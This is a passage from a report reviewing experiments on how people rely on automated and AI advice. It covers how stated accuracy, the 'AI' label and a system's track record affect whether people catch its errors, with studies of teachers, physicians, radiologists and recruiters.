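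### Does the size of an accuracy figure matter?

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 20 reviews, and each version of the experiment had 80 people. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while a simple machine learning model was right 87% of the time.

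People who saw the model's predictions without being told its accuracy were right 61.9% of the time. Those who also read that it was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time. That one sentence added almost 13 percentage points because people followed the model more, and the model was much better at the task than they were.

Lai and Tan then changed the claimed accuracy to 70%, 60% or 50% without changing the predictions. People generally followed the model less as the claimed accuracy fell, but the decline was small. Even people told it was 50% accurate followed it significantly more than people given no figure.

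People followed the model more when told it was no more accurate than a coin flip than when told nothing about its accuracy, though they had no good reason to. This may do little harm in this task, because people who are guessing lose nothing by following a model that does no better than chance. Giving people an accuracy figure seems to have mattered more than how high the figure was. Lai and Tan also got people to follow the model more by highlighting random words in the reviews as if they explained the prediction.

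The effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% accuracy meant being correct "5 out of 10 times". People then followed the model about as often as if they had read no figure. Some people may not have understood the percentage.

Lai and Tan use "trust" for the share of predictions that people follow, which this report calls reliance. This share counts right and wrong predictions together, and only about 13% of the model's predictions were wrong, so each person would have seen two or three errors. People who had read the 87% accuracy figure followed right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones, so they were not accepting every prediction blindly.

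In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach varied both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed in use. They measured how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's, and asked them how much they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what people had observed. This agrees with the quick correction of the 90% claim in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments.

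In one analysis, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people said they trusted it more than it affected their behaviour. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.5% of the variation in reported trust, but only 0.7% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model and 0.8% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. All three effects were statistically significant, but a questionnaire alone would have overstated the effect on behaviour.

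A figure for a single answer may have a stronger effect than one for the whole system. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people received diagnoses from an automated decision maker that also stated its confidence. When the stated confidence was higher, they were more likely to accept a diagnosis, including a wrong one, and they examined fewer pieces of information. This is some of the clearest evidence that a claim about accuracy can reduce checking as well as change the final decision. But it concerns confidence in a particular case, and someone can reasonably think well of a system while doubting one of its answers.

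### Belief in an AI that does nothing

Some researchers have tested the effect of describing a system that doesn't exist. They borrow the idea from medicine, where patients can feel better after a sham treatment because they believe in it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles and told them that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them. There was no AI, and the difficulty was the same throughout. People who believed they were getting help expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had done better.

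Kloft and colleagues followed this in 2024 with a task that required people to tell letters apart quickly. They told some participants that an AI would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it, but again there was no AI. The negative description did not lower expectations, and people tended to do slightly better with the sham AI whichever description they had heard. The researchers modeled the decisions and attributed this advantage to people gathering more information before they answered.

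That is the opposite of slacking off, but neither experiment shows that faith in AI makes people better at catching its errors, because the sham AI gave no answers that could be wrong. The experiments do show that some expectations are hard to lower with words. People in Mayer's and Barg-Walkow's studies lowered theirs readily, perhaps because they were reading about an unfamiliar product and had no strong opinion of it yet.

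Beliefs about a system's motives can also affect how people rate it. In a 2023 experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental health chatbot cared about them, was manipulative, or had no motives, and then had them talk to it. Those who believed that it cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. However, the experiment collected opinions of a conversation and gave people no set of errors to catch, and believing that a system cares is different from believing that it is capable.

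### Results by what the researchers measured

The table puts the experiments that bear most directly on missed errors first.

| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowden and colleagues | Expected reliability, high or low | Detection of one failure; trust | Better detection and lower trust when people expected low reliability |
| Spain and Bliss | "Expert" or "novice" aid | Targets reported, including false ones | More wrong advice accepted from the "expert", but only with poor images |
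| *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* | Stated confidence in each diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses accepted; information examined | More accepted and less examined at high confidence |
| Mayer and colleagues | Proven product or prototype | Checking and dependence | Students depended more on the proven product in the first 20 minutes; later differences not significant |
| Madhavan and Wiegmann | "Expert" or "novice" aid | How often people followed the aid | "Expert" followed more at first if 70% reliable; no difference if 90% reliable |
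| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | Claim of 90%, 75% or 60% for a 75% reliable aid | Perceived reliability; use | Low claim had a lasting effect on perceptions; use hardly differed |
| Lai and Tan | Claim of 87%, 70%, 60% or 50%, or none | How often people followed the model; overall accuracy | Small differences between figures; even 50% raised following above no figure |
| Yin and colleagues | Stated and observed accuracy | Switching to the model's answer; reported trust | Both mattered, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the observed one |
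| Rechkemmer and Yin | Stated accuracy, among other indicators | Agreement, switching and reported trust | Larger effect on reported trust than on behaviour |
| Kosch and colleagues | Belief in a sham AI | Expected and actual performance of the user | Higher expectations; no AI errors to detect |
| Kloft and colleagues | Positive or negative description of a sham AI | Expected and actual performance of the user | Negative description did not lower expectations; no AI errors to detect |
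| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Caring, manipulative or no motives | Ratings of a chatbot | Higher ratings for the "caring" chatbot |

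## Does the label "AI" make people defer or object?

The label "AI" can make people defer or object, and in some experiments it hardly matters. In the previous section's experiments, people read or heard how good a system was. People who see only the label learn where the advice came from, and have to judge how good the system is from what they already think of AI. To measure the label's effect, researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from another source.

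### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the label's effect on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, already graded 5 out of 10, and entered the grade they thought it deserved. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had.

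The grade of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, and the fair grade was 2. Teachers could easily work out the fair grade because a list next to the work showed which answers were correct. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

| | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
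|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the grade was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for things like the teachers' age, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the labels made no statistically significant difference.

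The label accounts for only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. The harsh grade was three points too low, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it corrected only about half of the error on average. Every group saw a suggested grade, so some of the remaining difference may reflect the teachers' own view of what the work deserved.

The finding of no difference for lenient grades is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when they analysed them together.

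The averages would look much the same whether teachers deferred to a strict AI or the AI label made them grade a little more strictly. Lower grades widen the gap when the fair grade is 8 and narrow it when the fair grade is 2, and both differences in the table fit this pattern. To settle this, some teachers would have needed to be shown a correct grade. If they had marked the work below a correct grade from an "AI", strictness would be the better explanation.

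If the experiment had included correct grades, it would also have shown whether the label made teachers accept good advice more often. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for an experiment that would measure how often teachers accept accurate and inaccurate AI advice.

The effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents most of these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, and the paper itself advises caution about the differences.

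### Did teachers think the AI was more able?

After grading, teachers rated the source of the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness and intent, and on how well they understood the reasons for the grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated how much the label changed a rating and how strongly that rating predicted the gap, then multiplied the two.

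For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30-point effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.14, or 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each path separately, and teachers who thought the grader able also tended to think it responsible. The researchers argue that teachers leave a strict AI's low grade alone because the AI seems competent and accountable. For lenient grades, by contrast, teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague on all five measures, and these lower ratings predicted that they would correct its grade more.

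This is weaker evidence than the comparison of labels. A computer assigned the labels at random, so the two groups of teachers should have been alike in every other way, but the teachers formed their own opinions of the grader. A naturally strict teacher might both admire a strict grader and give low grades, without either causing the other. The teachers also rated the grader after grading the work, and someone who has just left a 5 almost unchanged has a reason to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive.

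The paper's explanation also contradicts its reported results. The explanation requires teachers to have rated the harsh AI as more able than the harsh colleague, but the paper reports that they rated the AI as less able in both versions. Megalokonomou repeats the second claim in an interview for Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the product of the two steps can be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

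The experiment is good evidence that the label changed how teachers graded the harsh work, but poor evidence that they missed more of the error because they thought the AI was more capable.

### An AI prediction or a dipstick test

Danish physicians were reluctant to rely on an AI tool in *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026). In the study, 372 primary care physicians received six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the chance of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the chance again. For some physicians, the result came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records, and for others it came from a dipstick, a quick urine test they already used.

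The researchers described the dipstick and the AI as equally accurate, each detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of an infection, and a negative one should cut them to a third. A physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection should move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one. The weights that Huang and colleagues estimate imply that a typical physician would move to about 68% or 23% with the dipstick, but to 65% or 35% with the AI.

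On average, physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw AI results changed their estimate by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to comment that they distrusted it or to complain that they could not see how it worked.

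After a negative result, physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription if the result came from the AI.

The patients were invented and had no true diagnosis, so the study could not measure how often physicians caught mistakes. Physicians who ignore an AI's results will avoid its mistakes but lose its correct advice. The AI was also new to the physicians and the dipstick was familiar, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the AI label from that of unfamiliarity. Medical training teaches that a negative dipstick is good evidence against an infection, but the physicians had no such rule for the AI. They might have been just as wary of a new chemical test.

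### Slower answers, but much the same decisions

In van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues' *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), the label barely changed what people accepted. Forty-six people recruited online looked at X-rays of limbs, each with advice that a bone was or was not fractured, and had to agree or disagree quickly. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block of 196 images and from other participants in another. The advice was right about 65% of the time.

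People agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice, so they caught about three quarters of the errors. The “AI” label had no clear effect on how often they agreed, but they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI.

The researchers explained the delay with a model in which evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing builds up until one reaches a threshold. The thresholds were somewhat higher for AI advice, which suggests that people were more cautious with it and wanted more evidence before they either agreed or objected. A higher criterion would only have made them less willing to object. People also had a general preference for agreeing, which was at least five times as large as the effect of the label.

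A second experiment, with another 46 people, replaced "other participants" with trained radiologists. People again responded more slowly to the AI, by 47 milliseconds. When correctly told there was no fracture, they agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88% of the time. The label made no significant difference for images with a fracture. The participants were laypeople who had to answer quickly, and the researchers had chosen fractures that were easy to see, which may have limited the label's effect.

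### Aversion and appreciation

Earlier research had found that people sometimes defer to algorithms and sometimes object to them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the second tendency in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

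In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make an estimate, such as the weight of someone in a photograph, and let them revise it after receiving advice. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with experience of forecasting.

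The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use the model after watching it make mistakes, whereas Logg's judged advice from an algorithm they had not seen fail. Madhavan's result with "expert" automation fits this pattern. The label "AI" may therefore make people accept a system's first mistakes but reject too much of its later advice once they notice some errors.

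### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

The radiology experiment mentioned earlier shows how much holding back can hurt accuracy. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various abnormalities were. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

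Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their assessments improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but got worse when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.88, when the correct weight for each was 1. The weights are exponents on the odds, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of an abnormality by ten multiplied them by less than two.

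The AI sometimes made radiologists worse, which the researchers trace to a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when both come from the same image. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it.

Suppose 10% of X-rays show an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and decides it is harmless. Based on the same shadow, the AI estimates a 30% chance of an abnormality. Because 30% is higher than 10%, the radiologist treats it as new evidence and raises their estimate, even though they had already taken the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for real abnormalities, its 30% may even be a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, AI estimates between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, when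 ideal use of the evidence would have lowered them.

Huang's physicians made a similar mistake. In a second stage, some of them saw both the AI's result and the dipstick result, and read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They still treated a positive dipstick as new evidence, and prescribed almost twice as many antibiotics as when they saw only the AI's positive result.

Only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, so a good opinion of a system does not guarantee that people will fully use its advice. The experiment cannot show whether they underused the advice because it came from an AI, since nobody received the same estimates from a human colleague. Experts may give too little weight to any second opinion.

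### Following an AI too little and still missing its errors

Under-using an AI's advice often doesn't protect people from its mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a person working alone gets 800 right. Because some questions are hard for both, the person makes the same mistake on 50 of the 100 questions the AI gets wrong.

The person and the AI disagree on 200 questions. The AI is right on 150 of these and the person on 50. The person cannot tell which are which and follows the AI half the time, rejecting 75 right answers and catching 25 errors. The person finishes with 850 right answers, 50 fewer than if they had always followed the AI. They relied on the AI too little, yet still missed 75 of its 100 errors. On 50 of those, the person had given the same wrong answer as the AI, so being more suspicious when they disagreed would not have helped.

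Suppose that the label "AI" leads the person to follow the advice in 60% of disagreements. They catch only 20 errors, but they reject only 60 right answers, so they get 860 answers right. The label has made them miss more errors but also made them more accurate. If it had made them follow the AI less often, they would have caught more errors and got fewer answers right. A study that tests only wrong advice, as the one with teachers did, would detect the change in missed errors but not in accuracy.

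### What decides the direction?

The label's effect probably depends on what people compare the AI with. The teachers compared it with a colleague, the physicians with a test they knew well, and the people looking at fractures with strangers or radiologists. People may be impressed by "AI" when the alternative is a stranger but doubt it when the alternative is a test they trust. The fracture experiments give only slight support for this. For some images, people agreed a little more with radiologists' advice than with the AI's, but they did not agree more with other participants' advice than with the AI's.

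Professional expertise alone does not determine whether people defer to the AI or object to it. The physicians discounted the AI, while the teachers corrected less of its harsh error. Committing to an answer first does not seem decisive either, since both Huang's physicians and Logg's participants did so, yet only the physicians discounted the AI, and Logg's participants preferred the algorithm. The kind of mistake may matter more, if people expect machines to be strict or exact and find errors that fit this expectation more believable. The teachers' results are consistent with this idea, but they come from one suggested grade and two values of the fair grade.

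The label also changes several beliefs at once. A reader may think differently about how accurate the advice is, who will be blamed if it is wrong, whether it considered the individual case, and whether machines should do the job at all. We therefore cannot assume that perceived capability explains why people respond differently to the labels. Huang and colleagues gave both sources the same stated accuracy and still found a large difference, so either the physicians did not believe the figure for the AI or something other than accuracy put them off.

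An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the label and the stated accuracy independently and giving participants both right and wrong advice. Before showing any advice, researchers would ask participants how often they expected the source to be right. If participants treated an "AI" and a "colleague" differently despite expecting them to be equally accurate, the label would be affecting them through something other than perceived capability.

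## Does a reliable track record dull error detection?

People seem to miss more of a system's failures once it has built up a steady record, but that doesn't prove that their higher opinion of the system is the cause. When people learn about a system by using it, its good performance raises their opinion of it and also changes the work of checking it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the gauges and fixed any malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, they had to notice it and press a key.

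*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some people, the automation was equally reliable in every block, catching either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels. Everyone was told that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also to focus on the two manual tasks.

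After the first 40 minutes, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while detection stayed low among people with constant automation. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant automation caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people used to variable automation.

In the 1993 paper, the difference disappeared when people only had to watch the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that people with other tasks missed failures because their attention had drifted to those tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue.

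The researchers compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. Both averaged about 72%, so this comparison did not test whether more reliable automation makes users complacent, although people often cite the work as evidence that it does. Among people with constant automation, detection did not differ significantly between the 87.5% and 56.25% versions, but such small groups could show only a large difference. The 1992 report suggests that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that repetition strengthens this view. If so, detection suffered because the automation seemed predictable, and people needn't have thought it was especially good.

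The simulator also gave people no sign that they had missed a malfunction, because an undetected one disappeared after ten seconds.

### What else changes when a system improves

Suppose a firm replaces its document-checking software with a better version, and its reviewers start to catch a smaller share of the errors. They may think more highly of the new version, but they also encounter fewer errors, and the visual search experiments found that people tend to miss things that are rare. The reviewers also get less practice at correcting errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

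That last change can have a large effect on its own. Say the old version made 25 errors in every 100 documents, 15 glaring and ten subtle, and the new version makes only the ten subtle ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of glaring errors and 20% of subtle ones would have caught 14 of the old version's 25 errors (56%) but only two of the new version's ten (20%). The detection rate falls by almost two thirds, though the reviewer's opinion and effort haven't changed.

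People check a system less when it performs better, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), which combined earlier studies of automated alarms. When more of a system's alarms were genuine, people more often acted on them without checking. They also more often accepted its silence when silence was a more reliable sign that nothing was wrong.

Some of this is deliberate. In Schuler's own experiments, people searched images for threats while doing a tracking task, and they accepted some loss of accuracy on the images so they could focus more on the tracking. With experience, their behaviour moved closer to the best strategy Schuler had calculated.

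### When automation does more of the job

People may also struggle to take over when automation does most of a job and then fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that did different amounts of the work, from only gathering information to also recommending an action or carrying it out. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

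The contrast was sharper in the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped choose an action. The correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, though judging from the individual results, the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. People who still choose the action themselves may keep a better grasp of the situation.

These experiments varied how much the automation did, not how reliable it was. Doing a task by hand after a breakdown is also different from noticing one wrong answer. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, also doubt that data from such experiments can predict how people will perform with complex systems.

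### A model of AI quality and human effort

The study most often cited as evidence that better AI makes people careless is Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. It begins with a mathematical model in which a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good or weak. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The higher its precision, a, the more its scores cluster near 1 for good candidates and near 0 for weak ones. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

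sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹).

The recruiter can follow the AI or investigate. A right decision adds 1 to the recruiter's payoff, and investigating reveals the right answer for certain but subtracts C. Investigating is worthwhile only when the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter investigates less.

Suppose C is 0.1. When the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter investigates 80% of candidates and gets 1.0% of final decisions wrong. When it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter investigates 49% and gets 1.6% wrong. When it is right 99% of the time, the recruiter investigates 3% and gets 0.2% wrong. The accuracy of the final decisions therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

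Like the accounts clerk, this recruiter is right to check less, because the effort saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors. But an employer who cares only about errors would prefer the 75% AI to the 85% one.

The model also implies that underestimating the AI can only improve accuracy, because the recruiter then investigates more and, in the model, investigation always reveals the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, but argues that the basic tension would remain in a more realistic model.

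### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters online, at an average of about $40 an hour plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés and decided whom to interview, judging only whether a candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct.

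The recruiters judged the first four résumés alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 32 résumés without feedback, which provided the main results. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

One group had no AI. The others had what the paper calls "Bad AI" (right about 75% of the time), "Good AI" (right about 85% of the time) or "Perfect prediction" (always right).

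The recruiters did not see those names. They read that their AI had been correct in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. Recruiters with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes" on close calls, while those with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes". These descriptions were fair, but they changed together with the AI's real quality.

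| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| How often they followed the AI | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Dell'Acqua estimated the figures for the AI groups after adjusting for differences between recruiters. Recruiters using the 75% AI were one percentage point more accurate than those using the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on the other main measure, which gives more credit for being confidently right and less for being confidently wrong. There, the gap was about 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments).

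The difference in time is much stronger evidence. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. But they did not open significantly more sections, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

### How many of the AI's errors did recruiters catch?

Dell'Acqua does not report a detection rate, but we can estimate one from the table. Accuracy and following differ only on résumés that the AI got wrong, where catching the error counts towards accuracy and missing it counts towards following. If A is the recruiters' accuracy, f is how often they followed the AI, r is its reliability and D is the detection rate, then

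A − f = (1 − r)(2D − 1).

By this estimate, recruiters caught about 95% of the 75% AI's errors but only 52% of the 85% AI's. They also rejected about 31% of the weaker AI's right answers and 22% of the better AI's. Overall, the two groups were still about equally accurate.

The 95% figure looks suspiciously high, since recruiters without an AI were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters also followed the 75% AI surprisingly rarely. They would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time if they had ignored it completely and made unrelated mistakes. Perhaps many of its mistakes were on résumés that people found easy. If so, some of the gap in detection would come from the kind of errors each AI made, as with the document-checking software, rather than from how closely recruiters paid attention.

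In both groups, most of the wrong decisions came from rejecting correct advice. Per 100 résumés, recruiters with the 85% accurate AI missed about seven of its 15 errors but rejected 18 of its correct answers. Those with the 75% accurate AI missed about one of its 25 errors but rejected 23 of its correct answers.

### The popular retelling

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of recruiters who used AI from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment", followed the AI blindly, and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

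The paper does not support most of this. Recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than recruiters with no AI on both measures of accuracy, although neither difference was statistically significant. They spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters working alone, so the time gap between the two AI groups arose because the 75% AI made people work longer. They also rejected about a quarter of the AI's recommendations, so they were not following it blindly.

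Mollick also writes that recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time while those with the better AI did not. Dell'Acqua makes a similar claim about learning, but the 75% AI gave recruiters practically the same advantage over having no AI in both halves of the main stage.

Collins argues that the recruiters were the problem. They barely improved on the AI that was 75% accurate, and when they used the one that was 85% accurate, their decisions were only 74% accurate. For a simple prediction task like this, Collins would remove the people instead of trying to keep them alert. That makes sense if the only aim is to predict test scores, but an employer may also need someone to take responsibility for the decision or to notice things the AI can't detect.

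Collins also points out that the descriptions differed in several ways, so it's unclear what the recruiters reacted to. Collins predicts that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. A further experiment could give the better AI the weaker one's description. If recruiters then worked harder, what they were told would be at least part of the cause, as it was in Bowden's air traffic experiment.

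### How quickly opinions follow performance

Users can adjust to a system only as fast as they learn how good it is. In experiments that Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2022, students identified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, they saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Its reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90%.

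The students' estimates moved towards the true figure but never fully caught up with it. The adviser's latest results strongly influenced them, so one visible error could lower an estimate noticeably.

A simple learning model called the delta rule produces both effects. After each output, the user moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate).

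The result is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how fast the user learns. If α is 0.1 and the user's estimate is 90%, one error lowers the estimate to 81%, and about six right answers in a row bring it back. If the system's reliability suddenly drops from 90% to 70%, the user's estimate will still average 77% after ten more outputs. Cognitive scientists later compared several models using data from 240 of these students. A version with a fast and a slow learning rate fitted best overall, although the students differed a lot in how they learned.

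If people learn in this way, they will usually be too confident in a system that seldom fails. The clerk with the invoices, for example, stops checking when she thinks the software is more than 97.5% accurate. After a long run of right totals, her estimate is close to 100%. An error lowers it to about 90%, so she starts checking again, but after 14 more right totals it is back above 97.5% and she stops. If the software is really 97% accurate, she ought to check every invoice. But its errors come about 33 invoices apart on average, so she will often have stopped before the next one. Checking straight after an error helps only if errors come in clusters. She also has to find out about each error, as Hutchinson's students did, and that is unlikely once she has stopped checking.

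### Early and late errors

Two systems with the same number of errors can leave different impressions. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez observed that earlier researchers had focused on how often automation errs and almost completely ignored how its errors are spread over time.

Users' first impressions of a system can last. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people used an AI that recognised activities in cooking videos to check whether kitchen rules had been followed. People who saw the AI's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what it could do.

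This seems to conflict with Hutchinson's finding that recent results matter most. One possible reason is that Hutchinson's students had to give a new estimate after every answer, which drew their attention to the latest answer. People who are not asked for repeated estimates may settle on an opinion early and interpret later errors in light of it, as the 1992 flight simulator report suggested.

However, *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that whether errors came early or late no longer had a significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions.

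### Errors on easy and hard tasks

The kind of task a system fails at might also affect what people expect of it next. Modern AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. Someone who sees an AI fail at something trivial might reasonably wonder what else it can't do.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. If they won the chance and the tool succeeded, they earned 50 cents.

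The more errors people had seen, the less they bid, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen them on hard ones (25 cents).

People bid only six cents less for a chance to use the tool after it made five errors on ten diagrams than after it made one. If it kept succeeding at the same rate, that chance would be worth 25 cents on average after five errors and 45 cents after one, a difference of 20 cents. Some caution in judging the tool by its record was sensible, since ten diagrams are a small sample and people had to write their own instructions for the new ones.

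Participants answered questions before and after the task about how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy diagrams lowered those expectations significantly more than errors on harder ones. Their opinions changed slightly, but there was no clear change in what they would pay. In an exploratory analysis, however, Anthis and colleagues found that people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors if those errors had been on easy diagrams.

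The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they would have caught its errors. Someone might keep using an AI after it fails at something simple but read its next answer more carefully. Participants also saw every failure clearly, followed by a summary of the results, whereas in ordinary use people may not look for an AI's failures at easy tasks.

### When failures are rare and uneven

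A good overall record can hide a weak spot. Suppose an AI answers customers' questions for an insurance company. It is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 70% of the time on questions about a rare type of policy, which make up 2% of the total. Overall, it is right 98.4% of the time.

An employee who checks 100 of the AI's answers will see about two on the rare policy. There is a 49% chance that both are right, so about half of employees would have no evidence of the weakness. Many would apply the confidence they gained from ordinary questions to the rare ones, where almost a third of the answers are wrong. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would match the AI's average performance but lack specificity.

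More experience of the same kind helps slowly. After 1,000 answers, the employee would have seen about 20 on the rare policy, including six wrong ones, but also about ten errors on ordinary questions. To notice the pattern, they would have to catch the errors and remember which questions produced them. Checking 20 answers chosen from the rare policy would give them as much evidence about it as checking 1,000 from the usual mix.

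## Do fluent chatbots make wrong answers harder to reject?

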